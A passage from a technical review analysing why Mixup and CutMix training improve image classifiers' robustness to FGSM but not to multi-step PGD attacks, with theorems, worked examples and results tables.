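The adversarial loss is the highest loss an attacker can cause with a perturbation of limited size. Zhang, Deng and colleagues limited its Euclidean length to ε√d, where d is the number of pixel values in the image. Any perturbation that changes every pixel by at most ε has a length of at most ε√d, so this limit also covers the usual perturbation limit. To second order, the adversarial loss is

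L + ε√d · |p − y| · ‖∇f(x)‖ + ½ · (ε√d)² · p(1 − p) · ‖∇f(x)‖²

where ‖∇f(x)‖ is the length of the gradient. This closely resembles the Mixup loss. Both contain p − y multiplied by a slope, and p(1 − p) multiplied by a squared slope. However, an attacker moves straight along the gradient and so benefits from its full length, while the Mixup terms include only the part of the gradient that points towards other images.

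To connect the two, the proof uses a property of ReLU networks without bias terms, with or without max-pooling (a layer that keeps the largest of several neighbouring values). If every pixel value doubles, so does the score, and f(x) equals ∇f(x) · x. The proof also assumes that the average training image is zero, which a program can arrange by subtracting it from every image. For a correctly classified image, the slope term then becomes

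E[1 − λ] · |p − y| · |f(x)|

and the size of the score is

|f(x)| = ‖∇f(x)‖ · ‖x‖ · Rᵢ

Here Rᵢ is the absolute cosine of the angle between the gradient and the image, which is 1 if they lie along the same line and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose every training image has a root-mean-square pixel value of at least c_x, and so a length of at least c_x√d. Substituting this bound shows that the slope term is at least as large as the middle part of the adversarial loss, for ε = Rᵢ · c_x · E[1 − λ]. The same substitution works for the squared-slope term.

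Theorem 3.1 states the result for logistic regression and Theorem 3.3 for ReLU networks:

approximate Mixup loss ≥ approximate adversarial loss at radius ε_mix

ε_mix = R · c_x · E[1 − λ]

R is the smallest Rᵢ among the training images. If training brings the approximate Mixup loss down to 0.3, for example, the approximate adversarial loss at this radius is also at most 0.3 on average.

### How large the protected radius is

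Zhang, Deng and colleagues measured R on artificial data. They generated 100 points with ten coordinates each and trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 50 units. R was about 0.00002 at the start and 0.061 after training. With this value, the formula gives the following radii for pixel values between 0 and 1:

| α | E[1 − λ] | ε_mix if c_x = 0.5 | ε_mix if c_x = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
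| 1 | 1/3 | 2.6/255 | 1.3/255 |
| 0.2 | 1/7 | 1.1/255 | 0.6/255 |

A c_x of 0.5 is a high estimate, because c_x has to hold for every image in the training set, including the faintest. If the average image is a uniform mid-grey, only images made entirely of pure black and pure white pixels are that far from the average.

R is also likely to be smaller for photographs than for points with ten coordinates, because the cosine between two random directions in d dimensions typically has a size of about 1/√d. This is 0.32 for ten dimensions, 0.018 for a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 pixel values and 0.0026 for an ImageNet image with 150,528. Gradients of trained networks are not random, so these figures are only a rough guide. But if R were 0.0026, the radius for α = 1 and c_x = 0.5 would be 0.1/255, a tenth of the smallest change an 8-bit image can record.

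However, R is a worst case, the minimum of the values Rᵢ for individual images. The theorem also holds with a separate radius for each image, and in the experiment several points had an Rᵢ above 0.8. For α = 1 and c_x = 0.5, that corresponds to a radius of more than 34/255. Theorem 3.2 replaces the minimum with a constant that doesn't shrink as the training set grows, provided that enough of the data lies at a favourable angle to the solution. Ten-dimensional random data can't show whether many photographs lie at such an angle, so this would have to be measured on photographs.

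The ImageNet tests of Mixup used perturbation limits of 4/255 with α = 0.2 and 8/255 with α = 1. Both limits are more than three times the radius the formula gives for the toy value of R and the generous c_x, so the bound doesn't explain the accuracy gains in those tests.

Zhang, Deng and colleagues also trained two wide residual networks on SVHN, one with standard training and one with Mixup, and attacked both with FGSM on 1,000 randomly chosen test images. The Mixup network kept much more accuracy. They drew λ from the lopsided distribution Beta(5, 0.5), for which E[1 − λ] is 0.14, almost the same as for α = 0.2. The experiment confirms a gain under FGSM, but it doesn't test whether the mechanism in the theorem produces it.

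### What the theorem does not establish

The theorem applies only to two-class problems with the logistic loss, and it assumes that the network classifies every training image correctly. Standard residual networks don't meet its condition on bias terms, because their normalisation layers add learned constants. Both sides of the inequality are approximations and concern training images, whereas robust accuracy is measured on test images.

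A deeper limitation comes from the meaning of R. Dividing the formula for |f(x)| by the length of the gradient gives

|f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖ = ‖x‖ · Rᵢ

If the network is linear between the image and the decision boundary, where the score is zero, the left side is the distance from the image to that boundary. The protected radius is therefore at most E[1 − λ] times this distance, a limit of one third of the distance for α = 1 and one seventh for α = 0.2.

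A perturbation that covers only a third of the distance to the decision boundary can't change the predicted class. In logistic regression, this holds exactly for every correctly classified training image, with or without Mixup. In a ReLU network, it holds as long as the perturbation stays within one linear region. Within the radius it covers, the theorem therefore limits how much an attacker can reduce the model's confidence, but Mixup doesn't prevent any misclassifications of these training images, because the perturbations are too small to cause them.

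The radius also depends on the finished network. The inequality holds even for a fragile network, whose small values of Rᵢ give it a small radius. To explain the gain under FGSM, one would have to show that Mixup places the boundary further from the images than standard training does. Zhang, Deng and colleagues argued that R tends to rise during training because the loss keeps falling as |f(x)| grows, and R did rise in their experiment. But |f(x)| also grows if the gradient gets longer, and ordinary logistic loss falls with larger scores too, so the argument doesn't show that Mixup has an advantage over standard training.

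The theorem also does not separate one-step from multi-step attacks. It bounds the loss under the worst perturbation in the whole ball, so where it holds, it covers PGD as well as FGSM. Zhang, Deng and colleagues linked it to FGSM through the ball's radius, writing that Mixup can improve robustness against "small attacks, which tend to be single-step attacks". However, an attacker can also take many steps within a small radius. I-FGSM did this in the original ImageNet test, and Mixup hardly helped against it.

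### Why a shorter gradient does not stop FGSM

Smaller input gradients don't necessarily make a network harder to attack with FGSM, because FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient entry. Suppose a two-class network multiplies all its scores by 0.1. The gradient of the score becomes ten times shorter, but every entry keeps its sign. FGSM still moves every pixel by the full limit in the same direction, so it produces exactly the same picture. The network also classifies that picture the same way, because multiplying a score by 0.1 doesn't change whether it is positive. Its robust accuracy is therefore unchanged.

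What counts is the size of the gradient compared with the classification margin, the gap between the score of the correct class and that of a rival. Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, derived the relation for a one-step attack on a network that behaves linearly. Let z_y be the score of the correct class and z_k the score of a rival class. If the attacker moves every pixel by ε in the direction that narrows the gap, the gap shrinks by ε times the sum of the absolute entries of ∇z_y − ∇z_k. The prediction changes when the gap reaches zero, which happens at

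ε = (z_y − z_k) / ‖∇z_y − ∇z_k‖₁

where ‖ ‖₁ denotes the sum of absolute entries. If the gap is 4 and the sum is 255, the attack succeeds just beyond a limit of 4/255. Halving both the gap and the gradients leaves this limit at 4/255. Halving only the gradients raises it to 8/255.

The formula also shows that robustness can improve even if the gradients for the individual classes don't get shorter. If the gradients of the correct class and the rival class become more alike, their difference shrinks, and the attacker can't lower one score without lowering the other.

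For a CIFAR-10 network with adversarial training, the formula predicted 55.0% accuracy at a perturbation limit of 8/255, and Shafahi and colleagues measured 56.2%. For an ordinary network, it predicted 0% and they measured 13.3%. The gradient at the original image therefore imperfectly predicts how a network behaves elsewhere within the limit.

They also found that adversarial training doesn't widen the margin, although one might expect it to. On MNIST it shrank both the margin and the gradients, but the gradients shrank much more, so the ratio improved.

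In the original 2017 Mixup paper, Zhang and colleagues measured the length of the input gradient on CIFAR-10 at points on the line between two training images, and found it shorter in the Mixup network than in an ordinary one. This fits the idea that Mixup smooths the network between images. But the measurement doesn't include the margin, and it was made on blends of training images, while FGSM starts from an unmixed test image.

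### Soft labels reduce the margin as well

Mixup's averaged labels (soft labels) discourage large margins. In a two-class network, a predicted probability of 0.99 requires a margin of about 4.6, while 0.875 requires only about 1.9. If Mixup moved a network's typical prediction from 0.99 to 0.875, the gradient would have to shrink by a factor of more than about 2.4 before the network became harder to attack.

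Shafahi and colleagues observed this trade-off with label smoothing, which takes a little weight from the correct class and spreads it over all the classes without changing the image. On MNIST, label smoothing reduced the gradients, but the margin also collapsed and estimated robustness fell slightly. When they also added random noise to the training images, the gradients shrank dramatically, the gradients of different classes became more alike, and robustness rose.

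*Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* (2019) presents a more favourable view, in which label smoothing makes networks more robust, at least to gradient-based attacks, by reducing the difference between the class gradients. But its formula for a successful FGSM attack replaces the margin with a constant 1. Because this holds the margin fixed, any reduction in the gradients looks like a gain in robustness.

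Mixup resembles label smoothing combined with noise, since it softens the labels and perturbs the images together. Carratino, Cissé and colleagues (2020), in *On Mixup Regularization*, made the comparison precise with a different exact rewriting of the Mixup loss. They always treated the image with the larger share as the main one. Mixup then amounts to three changes to the training data:

1. Every image shrinks towards the average image.
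2. Every label shrinks by the same factor towards the average label.
3. Random noise with an average of zero is present in both the image and the label.

With α = 1, the shrinking factor is 0.75. For ten equally common classes, the correct class has an average label of 0.775 instead of 1, and each of the others has 0.025 instead of 0.

The noise in the image and the noise in the label are correlated, because both come from the same second example. Mixing in more of a dog image, for instance, also increases the label's weight on "dog". Label smoothing combined with independent noise lacks this correlation. Carratino and colleagues showed that, because of the correlation, Mixup's gradient penalty pulls the input gradient towards that of a linear model fitted to the training data, whereas independent noise would push it towards zero. In ordinary linear regression with squared error, Mixup leads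 to exactly the same solution as standard training, so the gradient doesn't shrink.

This account may also explain why averaging the images without the labels brought almost no accuracy gain on CIFAR-10. Under cross-entropy, the gradient penalty shrinks as predictions become confident. With two classes, it contains the factor p(1 − p), which is 0.109 at p = 0.875, about eleven times its value at p = 0.99. Soft labels keep predictions away from certainty, so the penalty still applies even to easy images.

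Carratino and colleagues tested their approximation by training LeNet, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. They left out the curvature term because it made training numerically unstable. The losses and accuracy still closely followed those of real Mixup, so the other terms probably account for most of Mixup's effect on ordinary accuracy.

Soft labels reduce the margin, which helps the attacker, but they also keep the gradient penalty active, which can help the network. Neither rewriting of the loss determines which effect is larger. To find out, one could compare the ratio of the margin to the difference between the class gradients for a Mixup network and an ordinary one on the same test images.

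## How CutMix differs from Mixup in its effect on gradients

Mixup blends every pixel of a training image with the corresponding pixel of a second image. CutMix replaces the pixels inside a rectangle with those of the second image and leaves the rest unchanged. Park, Yun and Chun (2022), in *A Unified Analysis of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation*, showed that, in its effect on input gradients, CutMix penalises a network's sensitivity to local patterns more than Mixup does, and its sensitivity to combinations of distant pixels less. This may be part of why CutMix does better than Mixup against FGSM on ImageNet, but Park and colleagues didn't test the connection, and their robustness theorem gives both methods the same guarantee.

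### One formula for both methods

Park and colleagues use the CutMix formula, M ⊙ x₁ + (1 − M) ⊙ x₂, for both methods. For Mixup, every entry of the mask M equals λ. For CutMix, M is 0 inside the rectangle and 1 outside it. This mask varies even when λ is fixed, because the rectangle's position is random. The analysis assumes that each entry of M has an average of λ, so in CutMix every pixel has the same chance of coming from the second image.

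They then extended the expansion that Zhang, Deng and colleagues had derived for Mixup, and obtained the same three added terms. The slope term depends only on the average of M, so it is the same for both methods. The curvature term vanishes for ReLU networks, which leaves the squared-slope term as the only difference. With g for the input gradient of the score at x, and r for a random training image, it is

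½ · p(1 − p) · mean over r of Σⱼ Σₖ aⱼₖ · gⱼ · gₖ · (rⱼ − xⱼ) · (rₖ − xₖ)

aⱼₖ = E[(1 − Mⱼ)(1 − Mₖ)]

The sum runs over all pairs of pixels j and k, including each pixel paired with itself, and the weights aⱼₖ are also averaged over λ.

### The weights for a pasted share of 0.25

Suppose the second image's share, 1 − λ, is 0.25. In Mixup, 1 − M is 0.25 at every pixel, so every pair of pixels has the weight 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625, however far apart they are.

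In CutMix, (1 − Mⱼ)(1 − Mₖ) is 1 if both pixels lie inside the rectangle and 0 otherwise, so the weight is the probability that the rectangle covers both. A pixel paired with itself has a weight of 0.25. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the rectangle is 112 pixels wide and high, and two pixels that are u columns and v rows apart have the weight

0.25 × (1 − u/112) × (1 − v/112)

The weight is zero once either distance reaches 112, because no rectangle of that size can cover both pixels. These are the weights for two pixels in the same row:

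| Distance in pixels | Mixup | CutMix |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0625 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.0625 | 0.248 |
| 28 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 |
| 56 | 0.0625 | 0.125 |
| 84 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| 112 or more | 0.0625 | 0 |

The formula leaves out the effect of clipping rectangles at the image border. Clipping doesn't change the chance that a pixel at least 56 pixels from every edge comes from the second image, but it lowers that chance for a corner pixel from 25% to about 6%.

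If the rectangle always keeps its full size, the average weight over all pixel pairs is 0.0625 for both methods, so CutMix shifts weight from distant pairs to close ones. The contrast is stronger for smaller rectangles. Averaged over all values of λ with α = 1, the weight of a pixel paired with itself is 1/3 in CutMix and 1/6 in Mixup.

### What the weights penalise

The squared-slope term is, in effect, a gradient-based estimate of the squared change that mixing would cause in the score. Mixup changes the whole picture at once, so a rise in the score from one area can cancel a fall from another, whereas CutMix changes only one area, so effects from distant areas can't cancel.

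In a simplified example, a picture is divided into four quarters and the CutMix rectangle always covers exactly one of them. Replacing the first quarter would raise the score by 2, replacing the second would lower it by 2, and replacing either of the other two would have no effect. Mixup moves each quarter a fourth of the way toward the other image, which changes the score by +0.5, −0.5, 0 and 0. These changes add up to zero, so the penalty is also zero. CutMix changes the score by +2, −2, 0 or 0, depending on where the rectangle lands, and the average squared change is 2. If replacing any quarter lowered the score by 1 instead, both methods would give a squared change of 1.

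For the same network and the same λ, CutMix's squared-slope term is therefore at least as large as Mixup's, because an average of squares is never less than the square of the average. This again assumes that every pixel has the same chance of coming from the second image. The lower weights on distant pairs remove the cancellation between distant areas without making the penalty weaker overall.

"Local" here refers to the scale of the rectangle, not of a single pixel. Suppose two neighbouring pixels have gradients of +1 and −1, and the second image differs from the first by 1 at both. Under CutMix, the two squared terms contribute 0.25 each and the two cross terms contribute −0.248 each, so the sum is less than 0.005. Under Mixup, the sum is exactly zero. Neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar values, so neither penalty does much to discourage a gradient that flips sign from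 pixel to pixel, although FGSM can use such a gradient as easily as any other.

### Gradients after training

To test whether training has this effect, Park and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, once without mixing, once with Mixup and once with CutMix. On validation images, they multiplied the gradients of pairs of pixels and recorded the largest absolute product for each distance between pixels. In the CutMix network, the products for close pixels were relatively small, as expected from the weights.

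This tests the pattern directly, but not the gradients' overall size, because Park and colleagues normalised the values to sum to 1 before comparing the networks. A CutMix network could have the predicted pattern and still have larger gradients than a Mixup network. The absolute values also don't show whether neighbouring gradients cancel each other.

The expansion is less reliable for CutMix than for Mixup because CutMix moves images further. When the second image makes up a quarter of the mix, Mixup moves the first image by a quarter of the Euclidean distance between the two, while CutMix typically moves it by about half. Park and colleagues compared the true and approximate losses for logistic regression on points in a plane and found them close. However, they simulated CutMix by swapping each point's two coordinates independently, so the comparison left out a distinguishing feature of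 CutMix, which is that it replaces neighbouring pixels together.

### The robustness theorem

Park and colleagues extend the Mixup robustness theorem to other masks. The conditions are essentially the same: two classes with the logistic loss, a ReLU or leaky ReLU network whose score equals ∇f(x) · x, training images that average zero and are all classified correctly, and a minimum image length of c_x√d. (The printed theorem has a maximum length, but the proof needs a minimum.) The approximate mixing loss is then at least as high as the approximate adversarial loss at the radius

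ε_cut = c_x · min( minᵢ Rᵢ · E[1 − λ], minᵢ E[s(M, xᵢ)] )

Rᵢ is again the absolute cosine of the angle between the gradient and the image, and s is the same cosine with each pixel's contribution multiplied by its entry of 1 − M. Because every entry of 1 − M has the same average, the average of s is the ordinary cosine multiplied by E[1 − λ], apart from its sign. The two parts of the minimum are then equal, and the radius is the same as the one Zhang, Deng and colleagues found for Mixup. If λ has the same distribution in both methods, the theorem guarantees equal protection for CutMix and Mixup networks with the same R, so it can't explain why one does better than the other.

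### No best rule for every task

Park and colleagues conclude that there is "no absolute superiority" among mixing rules. The effect of the weights depends on the images and on the network's gradients, so the best mask differs between tasks. They tested this on ImageNet-100, a hundred-class subset of ImageNet, by varying the size of the training crops. With large crops, which make objects look small, CutMix reached 64.4% accuracy and Mixup 58.3%. With small crops, which make objects look large, Mixup reached 67.7% and CutMix 67.0%.

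They had predicted this order, reasoning that close-range relations between pixels matter more for small objects. But the second difference is only 0.7 points, and the change could also be because a small crop already forces the network to recognise objects from parts, which leaves CutMix less to add.

They also built two hybrids. HMix pastes a smaller rectangle and blends the two images outside it, and GMix replaces the rectangle with a soft-edged round patch. The accuracies below are for ResNet-50 on ImageNet:

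| Training | Unaltered images | Centre blanked out | Common corruptions | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.7% | 55.3% | 42.6% | 8.6% |
| Mixup | 77.8% | 60.3% | 51.7% | 27.8% |
| CutMix | 78.0% | 71.5% | 44.2% | 33.6% |
| HMix | 78.4% | 71.1% | 46.4% | 35.0% |
| GMix | 78.1% | 62.8% | 46.0% | 31.0% |

Under FGSM, CutMix leads Mixup by 5.9 points, close to its 6.6-point lead in the original CutMix test. Park and colleagues use pixel distance to explain the results for blanked-out centres and common corruptions, but they don't explain the FGSM result. They argue that CutMix does better when the centre is blanked out because local detail survives elsewhere, while Mixup does better under corruptions such as noise because these damage local detail everywhere. FGSM also changes the whole picture pixel by pixel, so by the same reasoning Mixup should do better than CutMix, but it does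 worse.

The results for the hybrids are also inconclusive. Their weights lie between those of Mixup and CutMix, as does GMix's FGSM accuracy, but HMix scores higher than both. Its lead over CutMix is only 1.4 points, which could be due to chance.

The larger squared-slope penalty remains a plausible reason for CutMix's lead, since it could shrink gradients more without softer labels. It can't be the only factor, because Mixup led CutMix by 16 points in Saha and Garain's test on CIFAR-10. CutMix's rectangle scales with the image, so the pattern of weights is the same on small images. The reversal must therefore come from something else in the data, the network or the training.

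### Using more of the object

Yun and colleagues instead expected CutMix, like Cutout, to make a network use more of the object. Their localisation tests are relevant because a network that relies only on an animal's head will tend to mark just the head rather than the whole animal. On a set of bird photographs, ResNet-50 located 49.4% of the birds correctly after standard training, 49.3% with Mixup, 52.8% with Cutout and 54.8% with CutMix. On ImageNet, the order was the same, but the figures ranged only from 45.8% to 47.3%.

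CutMix networks also did much better on partly hidden objects. They did almost as well as Cutout networks, although only the Cutout networks were trained on images with blanked-out areas.

These experiments directly test whether CutMix broadens the evidence a network uses, but not whether broader evidence protects against FGSM. A comparison of the methods suggests that it helps little, if at all. Cutout improved localisation but added only 3.3 points of accuracy under FGSM, while Mixup added about 16 without improving localisation.

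There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that using more of the object protects a network against FGSM, which attacks every part of the object at once. Suppose a dog's head gives the correct class a margin of 2, and the absolute gradient entries there add up to 255. By the linear formula of Shafahi and colleagues, the attack succeeds once the perturbation size exceeds 2/255. If the network also uses the body, with the same margin and gradients, the margin rises to 4 and the sum to 510, so the limit is still 2/255. Using more of the object helps only if the added parts have a higher ratio of margin to summed absolute gradient than the head.

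Harris, Marcu and colleagues (2020) report a result in *FMix* that fits less well with the idea of broader evidence. They used Grad-CAM, which produces a heat map of the regions that contribute most to a prediction, and summed the heat over each CIFAR-10 test image. The average total was 146 for standard training, 162 for Mixup and 131 for CutMix. They took this to mean that more features contribute to a Mixup network's decisions. But the total depends on both the size of a region and its intensity, so it is an imperfect measure of how much of the object a network uses.

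Harris and colleagues base their explanation on how much each method distorts the data. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image and reconstruct it, and estimated how much information the compressed codes carried about ordinary test images. The estimate was 78.1 after training on ordinary images, 70.4 with Mixup and 83.2 with CutMix. They argue that Mixup works partly like adversarial training because its images resemble pictures with something added throughout. In their CIFAR-10 tests, Mixup did better than CutMix against uniform noise and against DeepFool, an attack that looks for a small change that moves an image across the decision boundary. This explanation fits Mixup's lead under FGSM on CIFAR-10, but not CutMix's lead on ImageNet.

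### Theories of the features CutMix teaches

Oh and Yun (2024), in *Provable Benefit of Cutout and CutMix for Feature Learning*, studied the question in a simplified model. (This is Chulhee Yun, not Sangdoo Yun of the CutMix paper.) In each artificial image, one patch holds a feature that determines the class, one holds strong noise, and the others hold weak noise. Some features are common, some rare and some extremely rare. The network has two layers and only two trainable neurons.

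With standard training, the network learns the common features. For images with rarer features, it memorises the strong noise instead. Its training loss is then so low that it hardly learns anything more. Cutout sometimes hides the noise, so the network also learns the rare features, but not the extremely rare ones. With CutMix, it learns all three kinds. If common, rare and extremely rare features appear in 80%, 15% and 5% of images, the theorems imply test accuracies of about 90% for standard training, 97.5% for Cutout and nearly 100% for CutMix. This is because the network guesses on images whose features it hasn't learned.

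CutMix succeeds in this model because it weights the labels by the number of patches taken from each image, regardless of which patches they are. At the lowest possible loss, every patch from training images of the same class contributes equally to the score. Oh and Yun suggest that Mixup works differently, since earlier theory traced its benefit to the first stages of training, while CutMix's appears later. The model supports the idea that CutMix makes a network use evidence from across the image, but the network also memorises the noise in those patches. Oh and Yun did not test their networks against adversarial attacks.

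*Towards Understanding Why Data Augmentation Improves Generalization* (2025) describes CutMix as removing some of an image's meaningful features and mixing in others. The paper assumes both effects, so it can work out their consequences for accuracy but doesn't show that real CutMix networks learn this way.

### Reliance on fine detail

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2022) claim in *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus* that Mixup and CutMix both push networks towards fine detail, but they cite earlier work for this and didn't measure the effect.

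Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019) tested Mixup but not CutMix in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*. They used the Fourier transform to split CIFAR-10 images into low frequencies, which carry broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies, which carry edges and texture. They then tracked a ResNet-18's accuracy on each part during training. With Mixup, the network picked up much more of the high-frequency information than with standard training. This is consistent with the gradient penalty, which does little to discourage sensitivity to fine patterns. But Wang and colleagues link the use of high frequencies to weaker robustness, so the finding makes Mixup's gain under FGSM harder to explain.

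Bai, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Vision Transformers by Revisiting High-frequency Components*, tested both methods on a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. On ImageNet pictures reduced to their low frequencies, CutMix improved performance most, followed by Mixup and then RandAugment, a method that applies random distortions such as rotations and colour changes. On pictures reduced to their high frequencies, the order was reversed, so CutMix helped least with fine detail, which contradicts a simple version of the claim.

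*Robustmix* (2023) also gives weak evidence against the claim that Mixup makes networks rely more on texture. It measures shape bias, the share of decisions that follow an object's shape when its texture matches another class. Mixup raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.3% to 22.7%, whereas greater reliance on texture would be expected to lower it.

If CutMix networks rely less on fine detail than Mixup networks, that could explain why they are more accurate under FGSM on ImageNet, provided that the attack works mainly through fine detail. Whether it does varies between networks. Bai and colleagues found adversarial changes concentrated in the high frequencies, while Huang and colleagues, who attacked an adversarially trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, found them mainly in the low frequencies. One could test the explanation by restricting FGSM to one frequency band at a time and comparing how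 much accuracy Mixup and CutMix networks lose in each.

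## What happens when the attack takes several steps

The advantage that Mixup gives a network under FGSM almost disappears when the attacker takes twenty small steps within the same perturbation limit. Lamb, Verma and colleagues (2019) measured this most clearly in *Interpolated Adversarial Training*, because they attacked the same networks with one, seven and twenty steps. A smaller gain can remain under a multi-step attack if the limit is very low. Researchers have tested CutMix much less than Mixup against strong attacks, and the few results give little reason to expect it to do better.

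### One, seven and twenty steps

Lamb and colleagues mainly propose combining mixing with adversarial training, but they also tested each method alone. They trained a wide residual network and a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN for 200 epochs each. The adversarially trained networks learned from equal parts unaltered images and seven-step PGD examples. All attacks could change each pixel by at most 8/255. The multi-step attack changed each pixel by 2/255 per step and started from the unaltered image, as in I-FGSM.

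These are the errors of the wide network on CIFAR-10, in per cent:

| Training | Unaltered images | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.43 | 56.92 | 99.83 | 100.0 |
| Mixup | 3.25 | 32.63 | 92.75 | 99.27 |
| Manifold Mixup | 3.15 | 38.41 | 89.77 | 98.34 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 12.32 | 41.87 | 50.97 | 54.87 |

Under FGSM, the Mixup network had the lowest error, nine points below that of the adversarially trained network. After seven steps, the adversarially trained network led by almost 39 points. After twenty steps, it classified about 4,500 of the 10,000 test images correctly, compared with about 166 for Manifold Mixup, 73 for Mixup and none for standard training. Mixup's gain over standard training shrank from 24.3 points under FGSM to 7.1 after seven steps and 0.7 after twenty.

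This comparison of mixing with adversarial training is fairer than the earlier one by Verma and colleagues, because one team trained and attacked all four networks at the same stated limit. For all three attacks, the adversarially trained network's errors are within about two points of those Mądry and colleagues reported, which suggests that the attacks worked as intended.

The PreAct ResNet-18 gave a similar result on CIFAR-10. Mixup cut the FGSM error from 78.11% to 38.32%, but the error after twenty attack steps was 99.88%, compared with 100% for standard training and 61.00% for adversarial training.

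On SVHN, the errors were as follows:

| Network | Training | Unaltered images | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide residual | Standard | 3.07 | 39.36 | 94.00 | 98.59 |
| Wide residual | Mixup | 2.59 | 26.93 | 90.18 | 98.78 |
| Wide residual | Manifold Mixup | 2.46 | 29.74 | 77.49 | 94.77 |
| Wide residual | Adversarial (PGD) | 6.14 | 29.10 | 46.97 | 53.47 |
| PreAct ResNet-18 | Standard | 3.47 | 50.73 | 96.37 | 98.61 |
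| PreAct ResNet-18 | Mixup | 2.91 | 31.91 | 98.43 | 99.95 |
| PreAct ResNet-18 | Manifold Mixup | 2.66 | 29.86 | 72.47 | 94.00 |
| PreAct ResNet-18 | Adversarial (PGD) | 5.27 | 26.78 | 47.00 | 54.40 |

Mixup's lead over adversarial training under FGSM was less consistent here. On the wide network it was only two points, about the size of the variation between runs, and on the smaller network adversarial training did better. Against a twenty-step attack, Mixup did slightly worse than standard training on both networks. The smaller network still classified about 13 of the 26,032 test images correctly when trained with Mixup, compared with about 360 with standard training.

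Manifold Mixup held up better at first. On the smaller network, its gain over standard training was 20.9 points under FGSM and 23.9 points after seven steps, but 4.6 points after twenty. A researcher who stopped at seven steps might have concluded that the defence worked. With a step size of 2, a pixel needs four steps to reach the limit of 8, which leaves three steps for corrections in a seven-step attack and sixteen in a twenty-step attack.

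The adversarially trained networks lost much less accuracy between seven and twenty steps, and further steps made almost no difference. In a separate test at a limit of 5/255, the error of the adversarially trained PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 rose from 43.68% after 20 steps to 43.83% after 1,000. Lamb and colleagues didn't run such long attacks on the networks trained with mixing alone, so the 6% accuracy that Manifold Mixup kept on SVHN might fall further.

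### A two-pixel example

A small example shows how several steps can succeed where one large step fails. Suppose an image has two pixels, and the attacker may raise or lower each by at most 1. The changes are a and b, and the margin between the correct class and its rival is

margin = 1 − 0.5a − 0.1b + 1.2ab

The classifier is right as long as the margin is positive. The formula is only an illustration, not a model of a Mixup network.

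At the original image, where a and b are both 0, raising either pixel lowers the margin. FGSM therefore raises both by the full limit, to (1, 1). The two linear terms together subtract 0.6, but the product term adds 1.2, so the margin rises to 1.6 and the attack fails.

Now suppose the attacker takes steps of 0.25 and recomputes the gradient each time. The slopes in the table show how fast the margin changes as each pixel's value increases. The attacker raises a pixel if its slope is negative and lowers it if the slope is positive.

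| Steps taken | a | b | Slope in a | Slope in b | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.2 | +0.2 | 0.925 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.8 | +0.8 | 0.425 |
| 4 | 1 | −0.5 | −1.1 | +1.1 | −0.05 |

After four steps the margin is negative, so the attack has succeeded. Two more steps would reach (1, −1), the worst point within the limit, where the margin is −0.6.

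FGSM fails because the best direction for the second pixel depends on the first. The slope in b is −0.1 + 1.2a, which turns positive once a exceeds about 0.08. FGSM uses only the slope at the original image, so it moves the second pixel the wrong way. A different limit wouldn't help, because the margin never falls below 0.925 when both pixels rise together.

Extra steps help the attacker only if they are small enough. With steps of 0.5, the attacker would reach (0.5, 0.5), find that both slopes were now positive, return to (0, 0) and repeat the cycle forever. With steps of 1, the attacker would alternate between (0, 0) and (1, 1). A complete description of an attack therefore includes the step size as well as the number of steps.

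A one-step attack also fails on some images with ordinary networks. In the CIFAR-10 test, the standard wide network classified 43% of images correctly under FGSM and none after twenty steps. The network trained with Mixup classified 67% correctly under FGSM and 0.7% after twenty steps. For about two thirds of the test images, FGSM failed to fool the Mixup network even though an adversarial example existed within the limit. Such a gap is one possible sign of gradient masking, in which the gradient is a poor guide to finding adversarial examples.

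### Directions that mixing doesn't cover

There is also a geometric reason to expect mixing to fail against stronger attacks. Verma and colleagues pointed out that it covers only some of the directions in which an attacker can perturb an input.

If each of the 3,072 pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image may rise or fall by up to 8, the permitted images form a box with 2 to the power of 3,072 corners. FGSM normally tries one of these corners. A multi-step attack also tries only a tiny fraction of the box, but it uses the result at each point to choose the next.

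Most Mixup images also lie outside this box. In the earlier example, one pixel had a value of 200 in the cat image and 40 in the dog image. A dog share of 5% lowers that pixel by 8, so any larger share takes the blend out of the box around the cat image. With α = 1, the dog's share is below 5% in only one draw out of twenty, and the same is true of the cat's share. At least 90% of the blends of these two images therefore lie outside the boxes around both. The rest all lie on the straight line between the two images.

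CutMix images are even less likely to fall inside the box, because a single pasted pixel that differs from the original by more than 8 puts the image outside it. Any protection CutMix gives a network within the box must therefore come mainly from what the network learns from much larger alterations.

Verma and colleagues suggested that mixed images might overlap with some possible adversarial examples. An attacker would then have to search a wider set of directions, which would take more computation. When Lamb and colleagues tested Mixup, twenty gradient computations per image, instead of one, were enough to defeat the networks on almost every image, which is little extra computation for an attacker who already has the network's weights.

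### Attacks with very small limits

Part of Mixup's gain can survive a multi-step attack when the perturbation limit is lower. In *Understanding the Role of Mixup in Knowledge Distillation*, Choi, Jeon and colleagues (2022) tested a small residual network on CIFAR-100 with FGSM and ten-step I-FGSM, using α = 0.2 for Mixup. The table gives accuracy in per cent. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the largest limit, 0.01, is about 2.6/255.

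| Limit | FGSM, standard | FGSM, Mixup | I-FGSM, standard | I-FGSM, Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 61.14 | 63.18 | 61.57 | 63.03 |
| 0.003 | 48.80 | 51.92 | 46.79 | 50.55 |
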